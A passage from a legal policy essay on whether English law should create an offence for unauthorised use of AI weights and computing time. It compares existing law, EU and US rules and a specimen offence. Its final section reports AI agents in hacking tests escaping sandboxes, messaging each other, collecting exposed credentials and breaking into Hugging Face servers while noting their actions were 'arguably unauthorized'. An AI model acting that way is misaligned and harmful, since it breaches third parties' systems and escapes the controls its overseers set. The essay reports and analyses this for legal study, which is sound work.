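Now suppose the engineer's manager had told him to run the customer's model to test a new server. The cloud company is responsible for the machine, so the manager's instruction may authorise the engineer's act under the impairment offence. His access to the weights may still be unauthorised, because the manager had no right to let him use the customer's model. The engineer would again have a good defence if he didn't know that.

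In the original case, the small developer is the victim of the unauthorised access. If the engineer used chips the developer had rented, the developer also lost the computing time and paid for his project. If he used spare chips, the cloud company lost the computing time.

The developer can testify that it never agreed to the use. The cloud company holds most of the other evidence, including the access records, the engineer's contract and the rules about customers' data. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to look beyond the employment contract to spoken advice and office practice. If engineers regularly started customers' models after a repair to check that they worked, the prosecution's case would be much weaker.

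The cloud company has a reason to cooperate, because it wants to show customers that it takes their security seriously, but the records that incriminate the engineer may also show how easily he got in. If the company says nothing, the developer may never find out.

### A tester keeps going after the deadline

Developers often let outside specialists test a model before its release. The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu) treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Suppose a tester's agreement ends on a Friday, but her login still works on Monday and she carries on with her own experiments for two weeks.

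She is like the man who borrowed a car to go to the station and drove it to Hastings the next day. Her permission ended on Friday, even if nobody cancelled her login. But a working login makes it easier for her to say she thought the developer didn't mind, and a friendly message telling her to take as long as she needed would probably end the prosecution. If the developer had refused her an extension, her defence would be very weak.

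Here the developer is the only obvious victim, and it holds most of the evidence: the testing agreement, the messages and the record of her logins. But it may not have a record of what she asked. Companies that sign the Code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the testers' express permission, because doing so could undermine the tests. Private experiments after the deadline are not really tests, but a system set up not to store her questions won't start storing them when the agreement expires. The developer might be able to prove that she used the model for a fortnight without knowing whether she used it to write poems or to find software flaws.

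Some testers may need a copy of the weights on their own machines, which makes them custodians. If such a tester keeps running the copy after the deadline, English law may deal with her less effectively than with the employee in Case 3, who made an unauthorised copy. The tester received hers with permission, so if courts decided that the access offence doesn't cover running weights on one's own machine, she might commit no offence by using them for another year.

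Developers could avoid many of these disputes by making logins expire automatically. An expired login would not stop someone from using a copy of the weights, unless the copy also needed the developer's approval to run.

### When English courts can hear the case

English courts can sometimes try people for computer misuse abroad. *Territorial scope of offences under this Act*, part of the Computer Misuse Act, requires at least one "significant link" with England and Wales for a charge of unauthorised access. There is a link if either the defendant or a computer containing the program or data they accessed, or meant to access, was there at the time.

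A British national who acted outside the United Kingdom also has a sufficient link if the act was a crime where they did it. Parliament added this rule in 2015. Before then, the courts had only "limited extra-territorial jurisdiction" over the basic offence, according to the official notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2015* (2015).

The table applies these rules to someone using the Californian developer's model without permission, assuming no other computer is involved.

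| Where the user is | Where the copy they use is | Can a court in England and Wales try them for unauthorised access? |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Virginia | Yes, because of where the user is |
| Toronto | London | Yes, because of where the copy is |
| Toronto | Dublin | Only if the user is a British national and the act is a crime in Canada |
| Edinburgh | Dublin | No, though a Scottish court could |

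The table omits the developer's location because it makes no difference. If a London developer kept its weights in Dublin and a Canadian in Toronto used them without permission, an English court could not normally try the Canadian under section 1, even though the main victim was English. Conversely, one of the people Microsoft named in its Storm-2139 lawsuit appears to live in the United Kingdom. If he was in England when he did what Microsoft alleges, he could face trial there, although Microsoft is American and its servers may have been anywhere.

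Automatic routing makes the outcome rather arbitrary. If the Canadian asks two questions, the cloud company might answer one from London and the other from Dublin, and only the first would clearly have a link with England. A prosecutor could argue that he meant to access the model wherever it was, including London. That argument has some basis, because an intruder need not have a particular computer in mind, but it stretches the idea of intending to access a computer in England. It would be safer for the prosecutor to get the cloud company's record of which data centre answered.

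The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance lists a looser link than the Act does: the activity "may have passed through a server based in the home country". A London server that only relays an encrypted message to Dublin doesn't obviously contain the program or data that the user accessed. If the server checks the user's password first, the prosecutor has a better argument, because the user has then run a program in London.

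An English court trying a British national for conduct abroad may have to work out foreign law. If a British engineer working in the United States runs a private job on her employer's cluster, an American court might well find, after *Van Buren*, that she committed no federal access offence. The English prosecutor would then have to look for a state offence, such as California's, and check whether its exemption for employees applied.

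Some of the more serious offences apply more widely. If an unauthorised act causes serious damage in England and Wales, or a significant risk of it, that is itself a link. An English court could hear the case if the Canadian used the copy in Dublin to attack English hospitals. The offence of unauthorised access with intent to commit a further crime can also apply when the further crime would take place abroad. Someone in Leeds who gets into a restricted model to defraud a Canadian bank can be guilty, provided the fraud would be a crime in Canada. The court assumes it would be unless the defence disputes this, in which case the judge decides without the jury.

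A prosecutor who can show a sufficient link to England may still need another country to arrest and extradite the user.

### Proving who ran the model

Some of the gaps in the evidence have technical solutions. Encryption protects weights in storage or moving between data centres, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before running the model. An engineer who controls the machine may then be able to read or copy them. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights in a part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't inspect.

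The developer gives the cloud company an encrypted copy of the weights and keeps the key. When a machine starts up, its hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the hardware and the software loaded on it. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's system checks the statement and sends the key only if the chip is genuine and the developer has approved that version of the software. The system also records the time.

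In the cloud engineer's case, this record could show that an approved machine received the key at 9.04 on Tuesday evening. If he had tried to load the model with his own software, the system would have withheld the key and recorded the attempt. The developer would also no longer depend entirely on the cloud company for evidence. And if each key lasted only a day, the tester's borrowed copy would stop working soon after her agreement ended, unless she had managed to extract the weights.

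Attestation can identify a machine and its software, but not the person using it. Investigators need usage logs for that, which typically record the account, the time, the network address and the amount of text the model processed. These logs are strong evidence against an outsider whose home internet connection matches the logged network address. They are weaker evidence when people share a login, because the log will show a contractor's account even when her friend was using it.

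A log is also weaker evidence if the suspect could have edited it. The cloud company can reduce this risk by immediately sending the developer a copy of each entry. It can also include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes are easy to detect. These measures would show that nobody had altered the log, but not that its entries were accurate when recorded. In the Post Office prosecutions, faulty accounting software helped to convict hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters, which is a good reason to test a company's computer records before relying on them.

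Hardware protection for weights is still developing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked adopting confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which engineers would still have to design and build, came eighth. Some of the report's writers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could profit from the report's recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND, the research institute that employs several of the others, arranged an independent review.

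Someone with physical access to the hardware also remains a threat. Researchers have extracted secrets from supposedly protected chips by attaching equipment to a server, and a cloud engineer could do that more easily than most people.

### The European Union's security rules

Companies have good commercial reasons to protect weights, and the European Union's AI Act also makes it a legal duty for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the Act applies to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An American or English developer can therefore be bound.

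Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the main provision, sets out the provider's duty to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A cloud company often owns that infrastructure, so in practice the provider has to get the company's cooperation by contract.

The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which accompanies the duty, mentions unauthorised access and model theft separately. Providers should therefore consider people who use a model without copying it, as well as people who steal it.

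The Code of Practice is more specific about unreleased weights. Companies that sign it agree to keep a register of every device and location where those weights are stored, and to have alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They also agree to check who has access at least every six months, and to vet employees and contractors who could read or change the weights. A company that did all this would have a good chance of catching the employee in Case 3 on Friday night. But the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance with the Act in other ways.

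Under the Code, providers must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the "exfiltration" of weights, within five days. Exfiltration normally means taking data out of a system, but the Code's definition covers unauthorised "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, so it might include opening the stored weights without copying them. A company that caught the employee in Case 3 on a Monday would probably have to report by Saturday.

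It is more doubtful whether the outsiders in Case 2 would. They never touched the stored weights, so the company would have to regard the intrusion as a serious breach for some other reason. The Code also gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could argue that the outsiders had caused no such harm. The Code uses the term "near miss" for an incident that could have been serious but wasn't. A near miss can be a reason to update the company's risk report on the model, but regulators would hear about it much more slowly that way.

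The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, shows that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to cover how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer", a phrase that doesn't mention use.

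A developer in California must report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". It then has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must separately report harm from a catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. In Case 3, a developer that discovered the copy in time to prevent any harm would not have to report it.

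New York originally planned to require more. According to the National Law Review, the 2025 version of its RAISE Act would have required developers to report unauthorised access to weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That might have covered Case 3 if the rented server was insecure. The state replaced this version in March 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same condition about death or injury as California's law.

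This is a poor rule for short-term misuse. An early report might allow somebody to prevent the injury, and a copy of a dangerous model is a cause for concern long before anyone is hurt. Lawmakers could have limited the duty to complete copies or to models with dangerous abilities. Either limit would have spared regulators reports about trivial incidents such as mistyped passwords, which lawmakers may reasonably have wanted to avoid.

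The amended New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The law gives developers 72 hours to report, and applies to models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

| | Whom it binds | Is unauthorised use without copying reportable? | Maximum penalty |
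|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market; the Code binds only companies that sign it | Possibly under the Code if someone gets at the stored weights; doubtful if they only query a hosted model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones | Only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe | $1 million per violation |
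| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with models in New York, with further duties for large ones | Only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

In both states, smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties in the table apply only to large ones. A large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. If it promised to cancel testers' logins on time and didn't, it could be liable even if nobody was hurt. That risk might encourage developers to promise less in their frameworks.

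A cloud company that only hosts somebody else's model has no direct duty under any of these provisions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that, for AI agents, rules built around disclosure by the provider don't deal well with responsibility divided among many companies. The cloud engineer's case has the same problem, because the company that must report may not be the one that knows what happened.

These laws also impose no penalty on the individual user. New York's law lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but it sets no punishment for that person. The contractor's friend, the cloud engineer and the tester could be prosecuted only under ordinary criminal law, and only if the police heard about them. A developer could send the European AI Office a full report of an employee's weekend use of a copied model without telling the police.

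## What would a separate offence add, and what would it cost?

Whether a separate offence would deal with unauthorised users better than existing law depends heavily on its wording. The specimen below is an illustration to criticise. No official body has proposed it, and a professional drafter would need to add more definitions.

### A specimen offence

> **Using AI weights or compute without authority (an illustration)**
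>
> (1) A person commits an offence if, knowing that they have neither the controller's consent nor other lawful authority, they:
>
> (a) copy unreleased weights, or run a copy they know somebody made without authority;
>
> (b) run a restricted model; or
>
> (c) use more than £5,000 worth of AI computing time in any twelve months.
>
> (2) Consent to use a model or computing time for one purpose is not consent to use it for another.
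>
> (3) A person does not commit the offence if they believe they have lawful authority, or that the controller would have consented if the controller had known of the act and its circumstances.
>
> (4) The maximum sentence is six months in prison. It is five years if the act leads to death, serious injury or serious disruption of an essential service, and a careful person in the defendant's position would have foreseen that danger.
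>
> (5) "Unreleased weights" are the weights of a model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train and that its developer has not published. A "restricted model" is a model of that size that its developer does not offer to the general public in any form. "AI computing time" is processing time on specialised chips in a data centre that trains or runs AI models. The "controller" of weights or a model is the developer, or anyone the developer allows to admit users. The "controller" of computing time is anyone entitled to decide who uses the chips.

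### Choices in the wording

California uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to identify frontier developers. Using it for this offence would exclude models such as a shop's sales forecaster, but it is a crude test. Outsiders usually can't find out how many calculations went into a model, so the prosecution wouldn't have to prove that the defendant knew the number, just as it needn't prove that a thief knew what a painting was worth. The threshold will also become outdated. A model distilled from a much larger one might be very good at hacking and still fall below it.

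Clause 1(b) is limited to models that the public can't use at all. Most people use leading models without receiving the weights, so a wider clause would cover an office worker who broke company policy by asking the company chatbot for a holiday itinerary. There is no minimum amount of use, because even one question to a restricted model may be dangerous.

The specimen sets a £5,000 minimum for computing time, adapted from the $5,000 exemption in the American hacking statute. At £2 per chip-hour, that buys 2,500 hours, so a hobby model that uses one chip overnight falls far below the minimum. Any fixed threshold produces odd results for cases close to it. Under the specimen, using 52 chips for a 48-hour weekend (£4,992) is not an offence, but using 53 (£5,088) is.

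The specimen covers both running and copying because an offence of copying alone would miss the outsiders in Case 2, and an offence of running alone would miss an employee who had copied a model but not yet run it. Section 12, headed *Taking motor vehicle or other conveyance without authority*, also covers anyone who drives a vehicle knowing that somebody else took it. Clause 1(a) applies the same rule to anyone who runs a copied model. The specimen has no equivalent of section 12's rule for passengers, because it might make a friend of the employee guilty just for reading the model's output.

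Like section 12, the offence would require knowledge rather than dishonesty. A jury deciding whether an engineer was dishonest would have to consider what ordinary decent people think of private jobs on an AI cluster, and most people have probably never thought about it. A written rule or a refused request can show what the engineer knew. The disadvantage is that the offence could also cover people who knowingly break a rule for good reasons.

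Clause 3 is close to the joyrider's defence. An engineer may know that nobody has approved her private job but still think her manager would have agreed, perhaps because he let a colleague do the same. Her belief must be genuine but need not be reasonable. The outsiders who reached Mythos could hardly rely on this defence, because they had gone looking for a model that Anthropic had refused to release.

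The aggravated form needed the most changes. The *Aggravated Vehicle-Taking Act 1992* dealt with circumstances "relating to the driving of or damage to the vehicle", but damage to the model is rarely the main concern with AI, so clause 4 covers harm to people and essential services. It also omits the rule that the harm must occur before the owner recovers the vehicle, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a set of weights. To compensate for omitting that rule, the prosecution would have to show that a careful person would have foreseen the danger.

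| Feature of the specimen | Origin |
|---|---|
| No need for an intention to keep anything | Section 12 |
| Knowledge that there is no consent | Section 12 |
| Defence of believed consent | Section 12 |
| Liability of later users who know what happened | Section 12, without the rule for passengers |
| Six-month maximum | Section 12 |
| Consent limited to a purpose | Court decisions on borrowed cars and employers' lorries |
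| Aggravated form | Section 12A, with foreseeability in place of the cut-off at recovery |
| Running or copying, instead of taking | New |
| £5,000 minimum for computing time | American federal law |

### Results in the four cases

| Case | Under the specimen | Difference from present law |
|---|---|---|
| 1: private jobs on the employer's cluster | Guilty if the jobs used more than £5,000 of computing time and the employee knew the employer would object | Considerable, because it is uncertain whether a permitted user commits the unauthorised access offence |
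| 2: restricted model used through a contractor's login | Guilty | Almost none, apart from a lower maximum |
| 3: weights copied for a weekend, then deleted | Guilty of copying the weights and of running the copy | Running the copy is clearly an offence, and so is a friend's use of it |
| 4: AI jobs run on stolen cloud credentials | Guilty above £5,000, or for any use of a restricted model | Very little, because computer misuse and fraud offences already apply |

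The employee who uses 64 chips without permission for a weekend would be guilty, since the computing is worth just over £6,100. It wouldn't matter whether the job made money, slowed anyone else's work or ran on chips that were otherwise idle. The judges who acquitted Michael McGraw in Indiana would have found that too harsh. A drafter could meet their objection by counting only computing time that somebody else wanted, but that would lead to a long argument in court about who was waiting for the chips.

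The specimen offence would also cover an outside tester who keeps running her copy of a restricted model after her agreement ends. She might not be committing an offence under present law.

### What it would add

A separate offence would have an advantage over theft, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the defendant meant to keep anything. The unauthorised access offence already has that advantage, so supporters of a new offence have to show that it would improve on computer misuse law in some other way.

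A better argument for a separate offence is that its name would describe the wrong more accurately. Lord Gardiner's story of the burgled company shows that the name of an offence can cause trouble for decades. "Thief" is a poor description of an engineer who used 64 chips for a hobby model, and "unauthorised access to computer material" is an odd description of what an employee did. "Using AI compute without authority" is at least accurate. However, the specimen puts two different wrongs under one heading. The employer in Case 1 loses machine time, while the developer in Case 3 loses control of a model, and the offender's criminal record might not show which had happened. Two offences with separate names would be clearer.

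The specimen would make the most difference in cases where someone has permission to use the weights or compute but uses them for a forbidden purpose. If an employee trained a hobby model on the company's compute, a court applying clause 2 would ask what the employee had permission to do and whether they knew they were exceeding it, much as courts have asked about lorry drivers. It wouldn't have to decide whether training a hobby model is a different "kind" of access from training the company's model.

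Wilson would presumably object that this lets a company decide, through its internal policy, who is a criminal. He argues in his thesis that an owner can set much finer limits on permission to use data than on permission to use a physical object, in ways the Law Commission did not foresee when it recommended the access offence. A lorry driver has to remember perhaps two or three rules about the lorry, while an engineer may have forty pages of rules. The £5,000 minimum meets part of the objection, since no policy could turn an overnight job on one chip into this crime. But it doesn't help staff who use a restricted model. If their employer banned all personal use, someone who asked the model for a birthday poem would have to rely on believed consent.

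Graded penalties are less of an improvement than they seem, because the Computer Misuse Act already has maximum sentences ranging from two years to life. The gap is in how the Act treats carelessness. Suppose the employee in Case 3 never thought about the rented server's security, and criminals took the model from the server and used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The offence of causing serious damage requires intention or recklessness, so a court might be able to convict the employee only of unauthorised access, which has a maximum sentence of two years. Clause 4 would raise that maximum to five years.

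Five years is a long sentence for carelessness, although Parliament has accepted heavy sentences for careless drivers who kill. The prosecution would also have to prove that this copy led to the attack, which may be difficult if the attackers could have used other models.

### What it would cost

In Cases 2 and 4, the new offence would mostly duplicate existing ones. Some overlap is harmless, as between joyriding and theft. But Wilson's worry that unauthorised access is replacing other offences would apply here too. A prosecutor might choose the AI offence because it is quick to prove, even when the defendant has committed a fraud.

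Copying the joyriding maximum would make this worse. The specimen offence has a maximum sentence of six months, compared with two years for unauthorised access. Parliament would therefore be creating a special offence for frontier AI with a lower maximum than the one for reading a colleague's email without permission. The users in Case 2 would have a strong reason to offer to plead guilty to the AI offence if the prosecutor dropped the computer misuse charge.

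A six-month maximum would probably also mean that only magistrates could try the basic offence. Prosecutors normally have six months from the crime to start a case of that kind, but a developer might not discover an unauthorised copy until an audit a year later. Parliament would have to extend the time limit, as it has for stolen vehicles.

Supporters could raise the maximum to two years, but the offence would then lose the lighter penalty that was much of the reason for borrowing from joyriding. A more promising reply is to limit the specimen to conduct that may not be criminal now, mainly large private jobs and the running or receiving of copied weights. The lower maximum would then apply where criminal liability is now uncertain, rather than displacing a heavier sentence. Outsiders who log in without permission would stay under the existing Act.

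The offence would apply to companies too. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, makes an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, warns that good compliance procedures are no defence and that a company can be liable even if it is the victim. If a head of research ran a £50,000 private job on the company's cluster, the company might therefore be guilty of using its own chips without its own consent. Prosecution seems very unlikely, and existing offences can produce the same odd result, but each new offence adds another way for it to happen.

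The harm to employees is easier to imagine. A 23-year-old who trains a hobby model on 53 chips over a bank holiday weekend has behaved badly, and most employers would sack him. A criminal record might also make it hard for him to get another job that needs security clearance, which may include a good share of the interesting jobs in AI. The Scottish Law Commission thought employers could deal with this sort of misconduct themselves, and nothing suggests that AI companies can't.

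Prosecutors need not charge everyone they could convict. Crown Prosecution Service guidance tells them to consider the public interest in computer misuse cases, as in others, and Lord Dilhorne relied on prosecutors' good sense in 1968. It's reasonable to expect good sense in most cases, but an employee who has fallen out with his manager can't be confident of it. The £5,000 minimum is a better protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

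### Researchers and whistleblowers

Security researchers complain that the Computer Misuse Act already deters them from useful work. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, notes that Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, has spoken of the Act's "chilling effect" on legitimate research. Sir Patrick Vallance recommended a statutory defence in a 2023 government review. In January 2025 Vallance, by then a peer and a minister, rejected amendments on the subject because they could "inadvertently create a loophole".

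Industry representatives told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but it is some evidence against the loophole theory. The British government is again promising a defence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of "national reckoning"* (9 December 2026), the reform will let "cyber security companies" test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply.

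Even laws aimed at companies can make researchers nervous, and an offence aimed at individuals would presumably worry them more. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that none of ten American state bills regulating frontier AI developers contains a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

The objection about researchers partly conflicts with the objection about overlap. A researcher who finds a restricted model open to the internet and types one question to confirm that it is open probably already commits the unauthorised access offence, so the specimen would add little to her risk. The new risk would be to people who study copies. If somebody leaked a model's weights, an academic who downloaded them to look for hidden flaws would commit an offence under clause 1(a), and so might a journalist who wanted to check that the leak was real.

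Whistleblowers are in more danger. Suppose an engineer suspects that her employer has hidden test results showing that an unreleased model gives useful help with biological weapons. She reruns the tests on Saturday without permission and sends the results to a regulator. She knows the company would have refused, so she can't rely on believed consent, and she has run a restricted model for a forbidden purpose. British employment law protects many workers who report wrongdoing, but not if the disclosure itself is a crime. Sending the regulator her results might be lawful, but sending a copy of the weights would not be.

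Parliament could add a public interest defence. Data protection law already has one for people who obtain personal data without permission, and it could be adapted to cover a person who used no more of the model than they needed and promptly told the developer or a regulator. But a defence that applies only at trial doesn't stop the police from taking someone's laptop, and few engineers would want to be the first to rely on it. A safer course would be to leave permitted users out of clause 1(b). The engineer's Saturday tests would then be a matter for her employer, and the employee who asked for a birthday poem would also fall outside the offence.

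### Four alternatives

| Option | Large private job by a permitted user | Running or receiving copied weights | Penalties | Effect on minor users and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen offence | Covered above £5,000 | Covered | Six months, or five years if aggravated | New risks for some employees, and for people who study leaked weights |
| No change | Uncertain | Mostly uncovered | Two years for basic unauthorised access | The existing deterrent to research remains |
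| Higher penalty or sentencing factor in the Computer Misuse Act | Still uncertain | Still mostly uncovered | Longer sentences for unauthorised access | Researchers already at risk face more |
| Theft extended to temporary taking | Possibly covered | Not covered | Up to seven years | Severe, and felt well beyond computing |
| Company duties | No offence by the employee | No offence by the user | Fines for companies | Small for researchers, but employers may watch staff more closely |

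The case for leaving the law unchanged is stronger than reformers tend to admit. Without new legislation, an employer can set a clear written rule against private jobs, making them more likely to count as unauthorised access. Lord Justice Buxton's test also supports waiting until prosecutors have failed in a real case. The weakness of waiting is that companies may keep such cases quiet.

A sentencing factor would be the smallest legal change. Courts could treat an unauthorised access offence as more serious if it involved a restricted model or the loss of a large amount of computing time. That would suit Case 2, where the present offence fits but doesn't specifically account for what the model can do. If the two-year maximum sentence were too low for the worst cases, Parliament could raise it. Neither change would affect the engineer in Case 1, who has committed no offence, unless Parliament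 also changed the test of authorisation.

Extending theft to temporary taking, by deleting "permanently" from the Theft Act, would not cover Case 3, the case people most want it to cover, because the developer has its weights throughout. It might cover the engineer in Case 1, if a court accepted that taking over 64 chips deprives the employer of them. It would certainly cover Lord Stonham's lawnmower borrower, if he were dishonest. Parliament would be changing property law for everyone to reach at most one of the four cases.

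Company duties work differently because they can prevent the misuse. An expired login or an alarm on large file transfers would stop many people whom a six-month sentence would not deter. British ministers are moving slowly in this direction. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Later regulations will set out the details. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches, though it notes that ministers haven't said whether they mean civil claims or statutory duties.

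Duties on companies can also produce evidence. According to Rep. Lieu's office, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives would require AI companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights. These records would help a prosecutor in Case 2, whatever the offence was called. But such duties do nothing about a determined outsider who has already got in. A company that complies with all of them may also still want someone punished.

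### When an AI agent does it

All four cases assume a person decided to use the model or the chips. But in July 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers without anyone telling them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models, chiefly an unreleased research model, could hack. The tests ran inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and the agents had to exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden answers. Some of the tasks may have been impossible.

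Some agents reached the internet through a system that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, and also used it to leave each other messages. They then looked for answers elsewhere. On 9 July, one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and kept it as a base for later attacks. On 10 July, an agent collected 14 publicly exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. By the next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

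The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Ballard Spahr (2026), an American law firm, says they took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during testing.

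One agent's written reasoning about Hugging Face included the words "This is arguably unauthorized." In an employee's notebook, that sentence would help a prosecutor prove intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports of the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a charge under the present federal hacking statute. Ohm and Bailey can both be right, because Ohm's comparison shows that the conduct was of a criminal kind but assumes the guilty mind that prosecutors would have to find in a real person.

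American lawyers disagree about how to decide who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent is used. In a case about Perplexity's shopping agent and Amazon's website, a federal appeals court suggested in August that under the hacking statute it is a person, not the agent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) remarks that the hard part is deciding which person. That might be manageable when a customer has told an agent to buy toilet paper, but it is much harder when the agent was told to solve a puzzle in a sealed test.

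Ballard Spahr points out that part of the federal statute already has a recklessness standard, but that standard applies only to the damage caused. The access itself must still be intentional and unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company this happened to could plead ignorance. He has a point about the later incidents, but knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent will break into a particular server. A court would probably treat that general knowledge as recklessness.

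FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, wanted some way to hold companies accountable but planned no legal action at the time, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reported in August.

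An English prosecutor would have similar trouble. The unauthorised access offence requires a person to know that the access they intend is unauthorised. The staff who ran OpenAI's tests meant the agents to break into test software, with permission. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act wouldn't help, because a senior manager must first have committed an offence, as Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains.

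The specimen requires knowledge, so it would fail for the same reason until somebody found out. Suppose that on Friday night an engineer asks an agent to train a model as cheaply as possible, and the agent finds a stranger's cloud credentials online and uses them to rent 64 chips. The engineer has committed no offence at that point. If she reads the log on Saturday morning, understands what has happened and lets the job run until Sunday, she is knowingly using the stranger's computing time, like a passenger who stays in a car after learning that it is stolen.

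Requiring recklessness instead of knowledge would cover more of these cases, but it would also expose to prosecution engineers who left an agent running overnight and employees unsure of the rules on private jobs. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports on a bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would extend the hacking statute to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubts that rewriting the statute for agents would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

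A separate offence for companies would fit better than a change to the specimen. English law already punishes companies that fail to prevent bribery or fraud, but those offences require a person to have bribed or defrauded someone. An AI version would have to be based on what the agent did and whether the company had taken reasonable care to stop it. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the company's position to owning a tiger and not locking the cage.

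On that test, OpenAI's timeline would matter a good deal. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant those observations were, and the tests resumed within days.
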